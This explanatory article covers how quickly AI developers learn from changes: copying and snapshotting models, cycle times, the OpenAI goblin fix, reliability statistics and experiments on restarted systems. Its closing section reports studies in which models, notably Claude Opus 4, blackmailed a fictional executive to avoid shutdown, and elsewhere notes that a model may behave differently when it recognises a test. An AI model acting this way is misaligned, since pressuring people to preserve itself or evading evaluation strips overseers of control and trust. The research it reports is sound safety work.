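# Feedback speed in AI development: copying systems, fast trials and the slower testing of new generations

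## How AI systems are built, copied and tested, and how this differs from ordinary software

Feedback speed in AI development is how quickly developers learn the effect of a change to an AI system. A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. Developers can copy the file exactly, run a thousand copies on one task, stop them all and restart from the same point, so they can answer many questions about how that model behaves within hours. Other questions take weeks or months, because developers must train a new model, wait for people to read results, or wait for the public to use the system in ways that nobody tried beforehand. Ordinary software also has fast and slow steps, but at different points in development. How far developers can rely on trial and error to make AI safe depends partly on which steps are slow.

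### How developers build a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass an input, such as a question or an image, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The model's weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network, and they determine how the model responds. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them. It starts with arbitrary values, then measures the model's errors on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times.

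In pretraining, developers train a network to predict what comes next in a vast body of text and other material. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering requests, so developers teach it one in post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other (preference tuning). They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule called the reward grades the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers then release the finished model by offering it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

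During training, the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, so that developers don't lose weeks of work in a crash and can return to earlier versions of the model. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published every intermediate checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, with roughly 47 days for pretraining and its extensions and 9 for post-training. These figures exclude the earlier research used to develop the training recipe.

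A set of weights does nothing until a computer loads it. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company with a popular model runs many at once. Each instance runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), runs the tools it calls and stores any notes it keeps between sessions. An AI agent, a system that works through a task over many steps, is a model in such a harness. A run is one instance's attempt at one task, from start to finish. A new round of training produces a new generation of the model, but changing the system prompt or adding a tool does not, because the weights stay the same.

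### What a copy of a running system contains

Copying the weights copies the model, but copying a system partway through a job takes more. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so an instance's record of what has happened so far is in the conversation, which consists of the user's messages, the model's replies, the results that tools have returned and anything the harness has saved as memory. A second instance with the same weights and the same text can continue from the same point, and a plain chatbot has little else to copy.

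A coding agent is harder to copy. It deletes files, installs packages and edits code, and none of that goes away when someone cuts the conversation back to an earlier message. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, set out what a faithful copy has to include: the files on disk and the working memory of the programs then running, both taken at the same moment. Restore only the files, and a running program still holds the contents of a file that no longer exists. Restore only the program's memory, and it carries on with files that have changed underneath it. (Systems engineers call such a copy a checkpoint as well; "snapshot" avoids confusion with saved weights.)

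Saving and restoring such snapshots used to take long enough to matter. On a set of software-repair tasks, Dong and colleagues timed two existing sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. One took about 0.8 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.6 seconds to restore it, and the other took 1.1 and 0.4 seconds. A cruder method, which copies the files back, restarts the agent and replays its earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds per restore. DeltaBox, the sandbox they built, records only what has changed since the last snapshot, which at each step averages 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. It restores a snapshot in under 2 milliseconds on average, and it can start 64 runs from one prepared state in at most about 5 milliseconds each. The gain is largest for methods in which an agent tries a step, backs up and tries another.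 Handling snapshots took 39–51% of these methods' total time with older tools, and DeltaBox cut that to 1–2%.

Two copies of an AI system restored to the same point usually act differently from then on. A language model typically picks each word at random from the likely candidates, favoring the more probable ones, so the copies' outputs diverge within a few sentences. Experimenters can therefore run a system many times from one starting point, perhaps a hundred, to see the different things it might have done.

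The undo functions in everyday products capture less than a research sandbox does. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user can rewind the conversation, the files or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, this covers only edits the agent makes with its own file-editing tools, so a file it deletes by running a command stays deleted. In Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the manual for an agent-building kit, rewinding is limited to a single session. Data that an agent shares across users or across the whole application stays as it is, and the programmer has to restore any outside system by hand.

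Developers often cannot undo an agent's effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, lists payments, messages and records in other people's databases among the effects that cannot be literally undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed. Restarting can even add to the damage, since an agent returned to the moment before a payment may pay again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism. Effects on people are the extreme case, since restoring the instance that annoyed a customer does not undo the customer's annoyance. Testers avoid these problems by using mock services and simulated users, but their results then strictly apply only to those simulations.

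### Cycle time and its four parts

The time from making a change to knowing its effect is the cycle time. It is a sum:

cycle time = build + test + interpretation + decision

Building may mean typing a sentence into a system prompt or training a network for two months. Testing means running evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Someone then has to interpret the results, and someone, often a different person, has to decide whether to keep, alter or drop the change.

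Running many copies of a system at once shortens only the testing. In supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained four candidate versions side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the result. Even if the evaluation had taken no time, the 48-hour cycle would have shrunk by at most a quarter.

When testing an agent, engineers at Anthropic separate the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did in a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the airline's database. A grader is the logic that scores the transcript or the outcome.

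A change in a benchmark score can be hard to explain. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), a post on Google's developer blog by the engineers Taylor Mullen and Christian Gunderman, describes a common trap in which a team runs a large benchmark, sees the combined score move by a few percentage points and has no idea why. The cause may not be the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on one benchmark of coding agents differed by 6 percentage points between the most and the least generous allotments of computing resources. The gap between the leading models on such benchmarks is often smaller than that. A team that sees a 3-point drop after a change therefore has to rule out its own machines as the cause first, which can take longer than running the test.

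### Four nested loops

Developers can change an AI system at several depths, and the cycle time grows with the depth. The durations below are orders of magnitude.

| Loop | What changes | Usual cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or harness | Instructions, tools and settings; the weights stay the same | Minutes for a quick trial, days or weeks with wide testing |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, starting from an existing checkpoint | Days to a few weeks |
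| Training a new generation | The weights, from pretraining onwards | Months |
| Learning from deployment | Nothing at first; use by the public shows what needs to change | A day to several months |

Fine-tuning Olmo 3 took about two days for the supervised stage and five for the final reinforcement learning. The team later continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to get a stronger model. A company that trains a larger model from scratch, and must first test new research ideas, should expect to take considerably longer than Olmo's 56 days.

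The loops are nested. Developers can do many rounds of fine-tuning between two generations, and they can try hundreds of prompts on each set of weights. Each pass through an outer loop also undoes some of the work done in the inner ones, because a prompt carefully tuned for the old weights may be wrong for the new ones. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, the company spends time before each release adjusting the Claude Code harness to the new model, because each model behaves slightly differently.

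### A bug fix in ordinary software

Suppose an online shop returns an error whenever a customer puts more than 99 items in the basket. An engineer reproduces the error, traces it to a line of code that leaves room for only two digits, and corrects the line. The engineer also adds a test for a basket of 100 items to the team's regression tests. A compiler turns the code into a working program, which takes seconds or minutes for a small system. The regression tests then run automatically, as they do after every change, to check that what worked before still works, and each test passes or fails.

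Engineers are more cautious about the release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, recommends sending a small part of the traffic to the new version and comparing it with the old version, which handles the rest. The small part is called the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. If the new version has a fault that breaks 20% of requests, and it receives 5% of the traffic, the share of all requests that fail is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. When the canary's error rate climbs well above the old version's, the release system stops the release and restores the old version. This is called a rollback, and it can happen without human intervention.

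Microsoft describes a slower variant, in which a new version goes to five rings of users in turn. The company's own staff, who have in effect agreed to put up with bugs, get it first, and the general public gets it last. Each ring should normally run the version for 24 hours before the next ring gets it, because some faults take hours or longer to appear. At that pace, a ten-minute edit takes most of a working week to reach everyone. For the most serious faults, engineers may skip the rings and patch the affected machines directly.

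### An unwanted behaviour in a model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a comparable repair to a model in unusual detail. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed a few stray mentions of goblins asked those investigating the complaints to include the word in their check, and they found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase looked harmless, and they did not pursue it for some months. With GPT-5.4 the word appeared even more often. This time the investigators found a lead, because two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses for which the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality.

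The cause was in training, where OpenAI had used a reward to encourage that personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the investigators audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem that didn't. No error message revealed this. The investigators found it by comparing large numbers of outputs with the help of Codex, the company's coding agent. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI infers that the habit spread during training, and explains that it could reinforce itself because the model's own outputs, including some that mentioned goblins, went into the fine-tuning data for later training.

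OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex immediately saw it mention goblins, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions. In terms of the four loops, the company used a change that takes minutes in place of one that had to wait for the next generation.

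### Why the model takes longer to repair

Some of the delay arose because for months nobody thought the goblins were worth investigating. The rest has causes that engineers at Google described a decade earlier, for much simpler systems that learned to make predictions from data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that such systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They observed that developers turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the behaviour they want as program logic. So when the behaviour is wrong, there is no line of code to correct. The shop's engineer could read the code and see the two digits, but OpenAI's investigators had to work back from a statistical pattern in the outputs to a cause in training.

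The same paper is the source of a slogan that engineers still repeat, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Sculley and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. If the typical values of *x*₁ shift and the model is retrained, the importance it gives to all the other inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings or the selection of data. In a conventional program, engineers keep the parts separate behind fixed interfaces and have tools that trace which code depends on which. Such tools were rare for data dependencies. Much retraining leaves most behaviour roughly unchanged, so the slogan is too strong if taken literally. But developers cannot tell in advance which behaviours will change (the goblins outside the Nerdy personality are an example), so they have to test everything again after each change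 to the weights.

Retesting everything is also less conclusive for a model than for a program. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) compare retesting a changed model to running unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of code. But the shop's basket accepts 100 items every time or never, whereas a model may handle a request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday with no change in between. One good answer therefore proves very little, and the tester has to compare success rates over many runs. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a model that drops 20 points on a general knowledge test after a change of training data, where something has clearly broken. A one-point drop is much harder to interpret, because the wording of the prompt, the settings and the state of the test machine also affect the score.

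Often nobody has written down what correct behaviour would be. A chatbot should presumably mention goblins sometimes, such as when the user is writing a fairy tale, but it is not obvious how often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics along with goblins, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Someone had to judge which mentions were acceptable before a test could be written to enforce that judgement.

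### Where the contrast weakens

The example of an online shop with one faulty line makes ordinary software look easier to test than it often is. In large systems, tests that combine many components can be slow and expensive. Google's engineers acknowledge that no test environment exactly matches the live service, so some defects appear only under real traffic. AI products are also mostly conventional software. Sculley and colleagues estimated that at most 5% of the code in a mature machine-learning system might be machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out.

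Claude Code had a fault of this conventional kind in the spring of 2026. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so at every turn, so the agent kept losing its record of why it was doing what it was doing. The bug passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April, fifteen days after the release, without any retraining.

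Changes to a prompt also weaken the contrast with ordinary software, because they can be as quick as any edit to code. On 16 April Anthropic shipped a line of instructions that capped the text between the agent's actions at 25 words, and on 20 April it removed the line. Four days would be a respectable correction time for any software, but the company had already tested the line internally for several weeks and seen nothing wrong. Engineers found the damage only when they removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Although each test may have been quick to run, choosing the right one took time.

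A company that has kept a model's old weights can roll back to them, much as it would to an old version of a program, but it can't withdraw a single behaviour this way. Google and Microsoft both advise engineers to release small changes often because they are easier to debug and undo, and a new generation of a model is about as large as a release can be. If OpenAI had gone back to GPT-5.4, it would have lost every improvement in GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 had goblins too.

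## What the statistics of repeated trials allow

To learn how often a model fails, a tester has to run it many times and count the failures. Because models are easy to copy, the tester can do many runs at once and get the count quickly. How much the tester can conclude from the count depends on how rare the failure is and on what the runs have in common.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. That means each run meets a fresh situation, drawn at random from those the system will face in use, and no run affects another. One run goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, the tester can ask how large *p* could be before such luck becomes implausible. By convention that means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the value of *p* for which

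(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For instance, a system that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

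By the same rule, a tester needs 3 million runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a million runs. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total. Systems that meet the standard often fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs.

Copies shorten the wait, because the runs can go on side by side.

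| Copies running at once | 3 million runs of 10 minutes | 3 million runs of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 years | 2,700 years |
| 100 | 208 days | 27 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 days | 100 days |
| 3 million | 10 minutes | 8 hours |

The last row is the minimum time, because running more copies doesn't shorten a single run. If an agent is meant to work unattended for a month, a full test of it takes at least a month.

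Someone or something also has to grade 3 million results. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good run in 10,000, people have to review 300 false alarms. If the grader misses half of the real failures, the tester needs 6 million clean runs to support the same claim.

A failure rate of one in a million is still high for a popular product. At 100 million uses a day, it means about 100 failures a day, and the public reaches 3 million uses in 43 minutes. To show that the system would fail less than once a day, the developer would need 300 million clean runs, which would take 10,000 copies about seven months at ten minutes per run.

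### Comparing two generations

Developers often have an easier question, which is whether a new generation fails less often than the old one. The number of runs then depends mainly on the gap between the two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The usual formula for the runs needed of each model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% (the power). To tell a 2% failure rate from 1%, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each model. A company with 10,000 copies can do all 4,600 runs at once and have the answer in the time one run takes. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 runs of each model, and telling two in a million from one in a million takes about 23.5 million.

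Testers can get more from the same number of runs by giving both models the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the scores question by question rather than comparing two averages. Some questions are hard for every model, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the two models' expected scores on a question, then

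variance of the paired difference = variance of the unpaired difference − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*

In Miller's worked example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance by a third, as much as adding 50% more questions would. Even so, an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and many have fewer. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164.

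Clustered questions cause the opposite problem, making an evaluation look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this with real models, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the average score) was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so one three times as large means the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. On a set of school mathematics problems that repeats each problem in ten languages, the same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error.

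### Copies of one model share its faults

Running the same questions again and again creates clusters of a more extreme kind. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = [Var(*x*) + E(σ²)/*K*] / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *K* is the number of times the model answers each one. Var(*x*) measures how much the model's expected score differs from question to question, and E(σ²) measures how much its answers to one question vary by chance. Extra copies raise *K*, which shrinks only the chance part. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluation with 198 questions and one answer to each can reliably detect a difference between two models as small as 13.2 points. Ten answers to each question lower this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6 points.

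This problem is worse for rare failures. Suppose that a company does its 3 million runs by giving a model 1,000 tasks, 3,000 times each. One task in 10,000, perhaps one involving an odd file format, makes this model fail every time. The chance that the company's 1,000 tasks include none of these is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. So the company will very probably see 3 million clean runs and announce a failure rate below one in a million, when the real rate is one in 10,000. It applied the rule of three to 3 million runs, but it had only 1,000 independent trials, which support a bound of only 0.3%.

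Each of 10,000 light bulbs tested in a factory has its own small defects, whereas 10,000 instances of a model run on the same weights. Every instance of GPT-5.4, for example, had the same tendency to mention goblins. More runs therefore reduce the error in estimates of a model's behaviour in the situations that the testers chose, but don't show how it behaves in situations they didn't try. Even in the chosen situations, the results may not hold outside the test, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it.

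Even programs written by different people tend to fail together. In the 1980s some engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million times, two of them will fail at the same moment only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

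*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why two versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if version A fails on an input, version B is more likely to fail on it too. Two instances of one model have far more in common than two teams of programmers. If a company uses a second instance to check the first, and each overlooks one serious error in 1,000, the pair might overlook one in a million if their misses are independent, or one in 1,000 if they miss the same errors. The company has to measure the pair's actual rate.

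### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models, when they tried to certify aircraft software. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

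In 1993 Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait is 114 years, and a single failure is far too little data for a good estimate. They added that cost rarely allowed more than ten copies. Copies of an AI model are much cheaper, and a company that could run a million of them would cut the wait to about 14 months, if it could also supply a million streams of realistic and different situations.

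Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that can run faster in testing than in service. If a program receives one input a month in service and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, then 16 days of testing are enough. This partly applies to some AI agents. An agent that handles an office's post spends most of its time waiting for people to reply, and a simulator can reply at once. Testing an agent that computes for eight hours without a break can't be sped up this way. Butler and Finelli also warned that a tester must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

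Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. Their observer starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*₀. The probability that it will survive a further time *t* is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are therefore even. For the AI system with 3 million clean runs, the formula gives a 3% chance of getting through the first day's 100 million uses without a failure.

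An observer who knows something about the program beforehand can be more hopeful, but mostly because of that prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins. A good record with earlier products isn't enough to justify that belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should give it a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. After five trouble-free generations of a model, that probability is 6/7, assuming the sixth resembles the others.

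Finding and repairing faults improves a program, but more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military command system whose engineers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Engineers remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest can cause failures very rarely. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so the tester can't simply count the hours the old program ran without failure as evidence for the repaired one. This matters more with AI models because retraining changes weights throughout the network, so strictly the count of failure-free hours starts again with each generation.

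In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before they put the cars on sale.

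A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered roughly the shorter distance. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Clear results came sooner for more common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of those miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

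This is strong evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers where they operate, but it came from carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock's argument implied it would have to. It also covers only some kinds of driving, because Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The RAND calculation of 275 million miles also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, but developers keep updating theirs.

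Some reliability researchers think that Kalra and Paddock framed the problem badly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one of them objects that the RAND calculation leaves out everything about a car except its miles without accidents, although nobody develops a car that way. This researcher would rather ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by careful design, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini had reached much the same position in 1993.

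### Making rare events common

If a failure is too rare to wait for, testers can provoke it and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a self-driving car in simulated traffic. Most of the time the surrounding vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them do something dangerous, such as changing lanes at the wrong time.

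A raw count of crashes in this traffic would be far too high, so the method gives each crash a weight:

weight = probability of these events in natural traffic / probability of the same events in the test

If a manoeuvre happens once in 10,000 drives on real roads and once in ten in the test, a test crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. Adding up the weighted crashes and dividing by the number of tests gives, on average, the crash rate on real roads.

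Crashes are so rare that a network learns nothing about them from most driving data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained theirs only on the moments when a crash was a real possibility. On the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on all the data made no progress.

In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and once in 310 in the hostile traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives in natural traffic to estimate the crash rate to a set precision. With the hostile traffic they needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer, and the weighted estimate agreed with the estimate from natural traffic. Across their experiments, the gain ranged from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold.

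The weights are only as accurate as the model of natural traffic used to calculate them. If that model leaves out a kind of event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, the test will never produce it and the estimate will be too low, however many drives it includes. The method also needs a probability for each sequence of events. Researchers can estimate this from recordings for highway drivers, who can do little except steer, brake and accelerate. Developers of a language model have logs of past requests, but estimating the probability of each possible request is much harder.

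### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, leave the requests as they are and extract more information from each one. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. But each request has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, perhaps one in a hundred or one in a billion, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that has never produced a harmful answer can still have a relatively high elicitation probability, and the highest of these probabilities in a small test help estimate how likely bad behaviour is over a larger number of requests.

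Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the worst to expect among *n* requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, suggests that for large *n*, −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) should rise in a straight line with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n* to make their forecast.

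The exponent of the worst probability therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a bad answer and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 requests is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and for 100,000 requests it is about one in 2,400. For a million requests it is about one in 340, so the tester would expect a serious problem at that scale without having seen any bad answers.

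To check this, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer. This took little computation, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers could calculate the likelihood without generating any answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, they did so 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

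For safety, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The forecasts also worked for a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power or keep it from being shut down. They predicted the highest probability of such a choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

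The method saves less when the behaviour is hard to measure from next-word probabilities. Many differently worded answers can contain the same dangerous instructions, so for a more realistic test Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 answers to each request, and sometimes 500. They used a smaller model and 10,000 requests per substance. In 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. For an agent whose runs last eight hours, 100 runs of each of 1,000 tasks would occupy 10,000 copies for more than three days. That is much less than the 100 days needed for 3 million clean runs. But 100 runs of a task will usually miss any failure much rarer than one in 100, and the forecast depends on measuring such small probabilities.

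Because the line is fitted to ten points, an unlucky sample can tilt it, and a small test may stop short of the extremes where the straight line begins. The longest extrapolations that Jones and colleagues checked were about a thousandfold. They expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of requests, where checking it in advance would be impractical. Butler and Finelli objected to this step in 1993, arguing that a statistical model that fits moderately rare failures may not fit extremely rare ones, and that no feasible experiment could show whether it does. Going from a test of 1,000 requests to a day with 100 million is a hundred-thousandfold extrapolation, a hundred times larger than any that has been checked.

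The forecasts also assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, although attackers change their requests when the first ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic and updating the forecast as it changes. This can warn a developer before the first bad answer appears, but only once the model is in use.

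## Experiments on copied and restarted AI systems

Developers run experiments to find out why a model misbehaves, because counting failures only measures how often it does. They can put a model back in the same situation as often as they like, change one thing about that situation, or stop a run halfway and find out how else it could have ended.

### Repeating a situation and changing one detail

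The simplest experiment gives many instances the same instructions and files and counts how often they take each action. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of the email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. They ran this scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

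Lynch and colleagues then changed only the scenario, keeping the weights and tools the same. No model blackmailed anyone when the scenario threatened neither the model nor its assigned goal, but several did when the only threat was replacement. A gap of 96 points in 100 runs is too large to be due to chance, so the edits must explain the difference.

Researchers can also change a setting, such as how much a model reasons before it acts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave some models the same tasks with more or less reasoning. More reasoning lowered accuracy in most cases, which few developers would have guessed without trying it.

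Researchers can test an AI model on two versions of a set of emails, starting it from the same initial state each time. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the first version when reading the second. Psychologists therefore randomly assign different people to each version and compare the averages, which doesn't show how any one person would have acted in the other group. A result from one model applies only to that model, so the next generation needs a new experiment.

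### Branching a run partway through

Many current models write out a long train of thought before they answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues worked out which sentences in it decide the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a finished solution and cut it off just before one of its sentences.
2. Let the model continue from the cut 100 times, each time to a final answer.
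3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence means something different from the original one.
4. Compare their final answers with those of continuations that start after the original sentence.

If the answers differ a lot, the sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues ran this test on every sentence of 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged about 144 sentences, so each solution required about 14,400 continuations on average.

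One problem was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Its five hexadecimal digits stand for four binary digits each, making 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. The model was on course to answer 20 when, in its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal and counting from there. That proposal sharply raised the share of branches that ended with 19. Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or went back over a doubtful step mattered more, on average, than sentences that did the arithmetic.

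The same group studied the blackmail scenario in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). Models that blackmail the executive often write beforehand that they need to preserve themselves, and someone reading a single transcript would take this as the motive. Macar and colleagues had the model write something else in place of those sentences. The rate of blackmail hardly changed, so the stated reason had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

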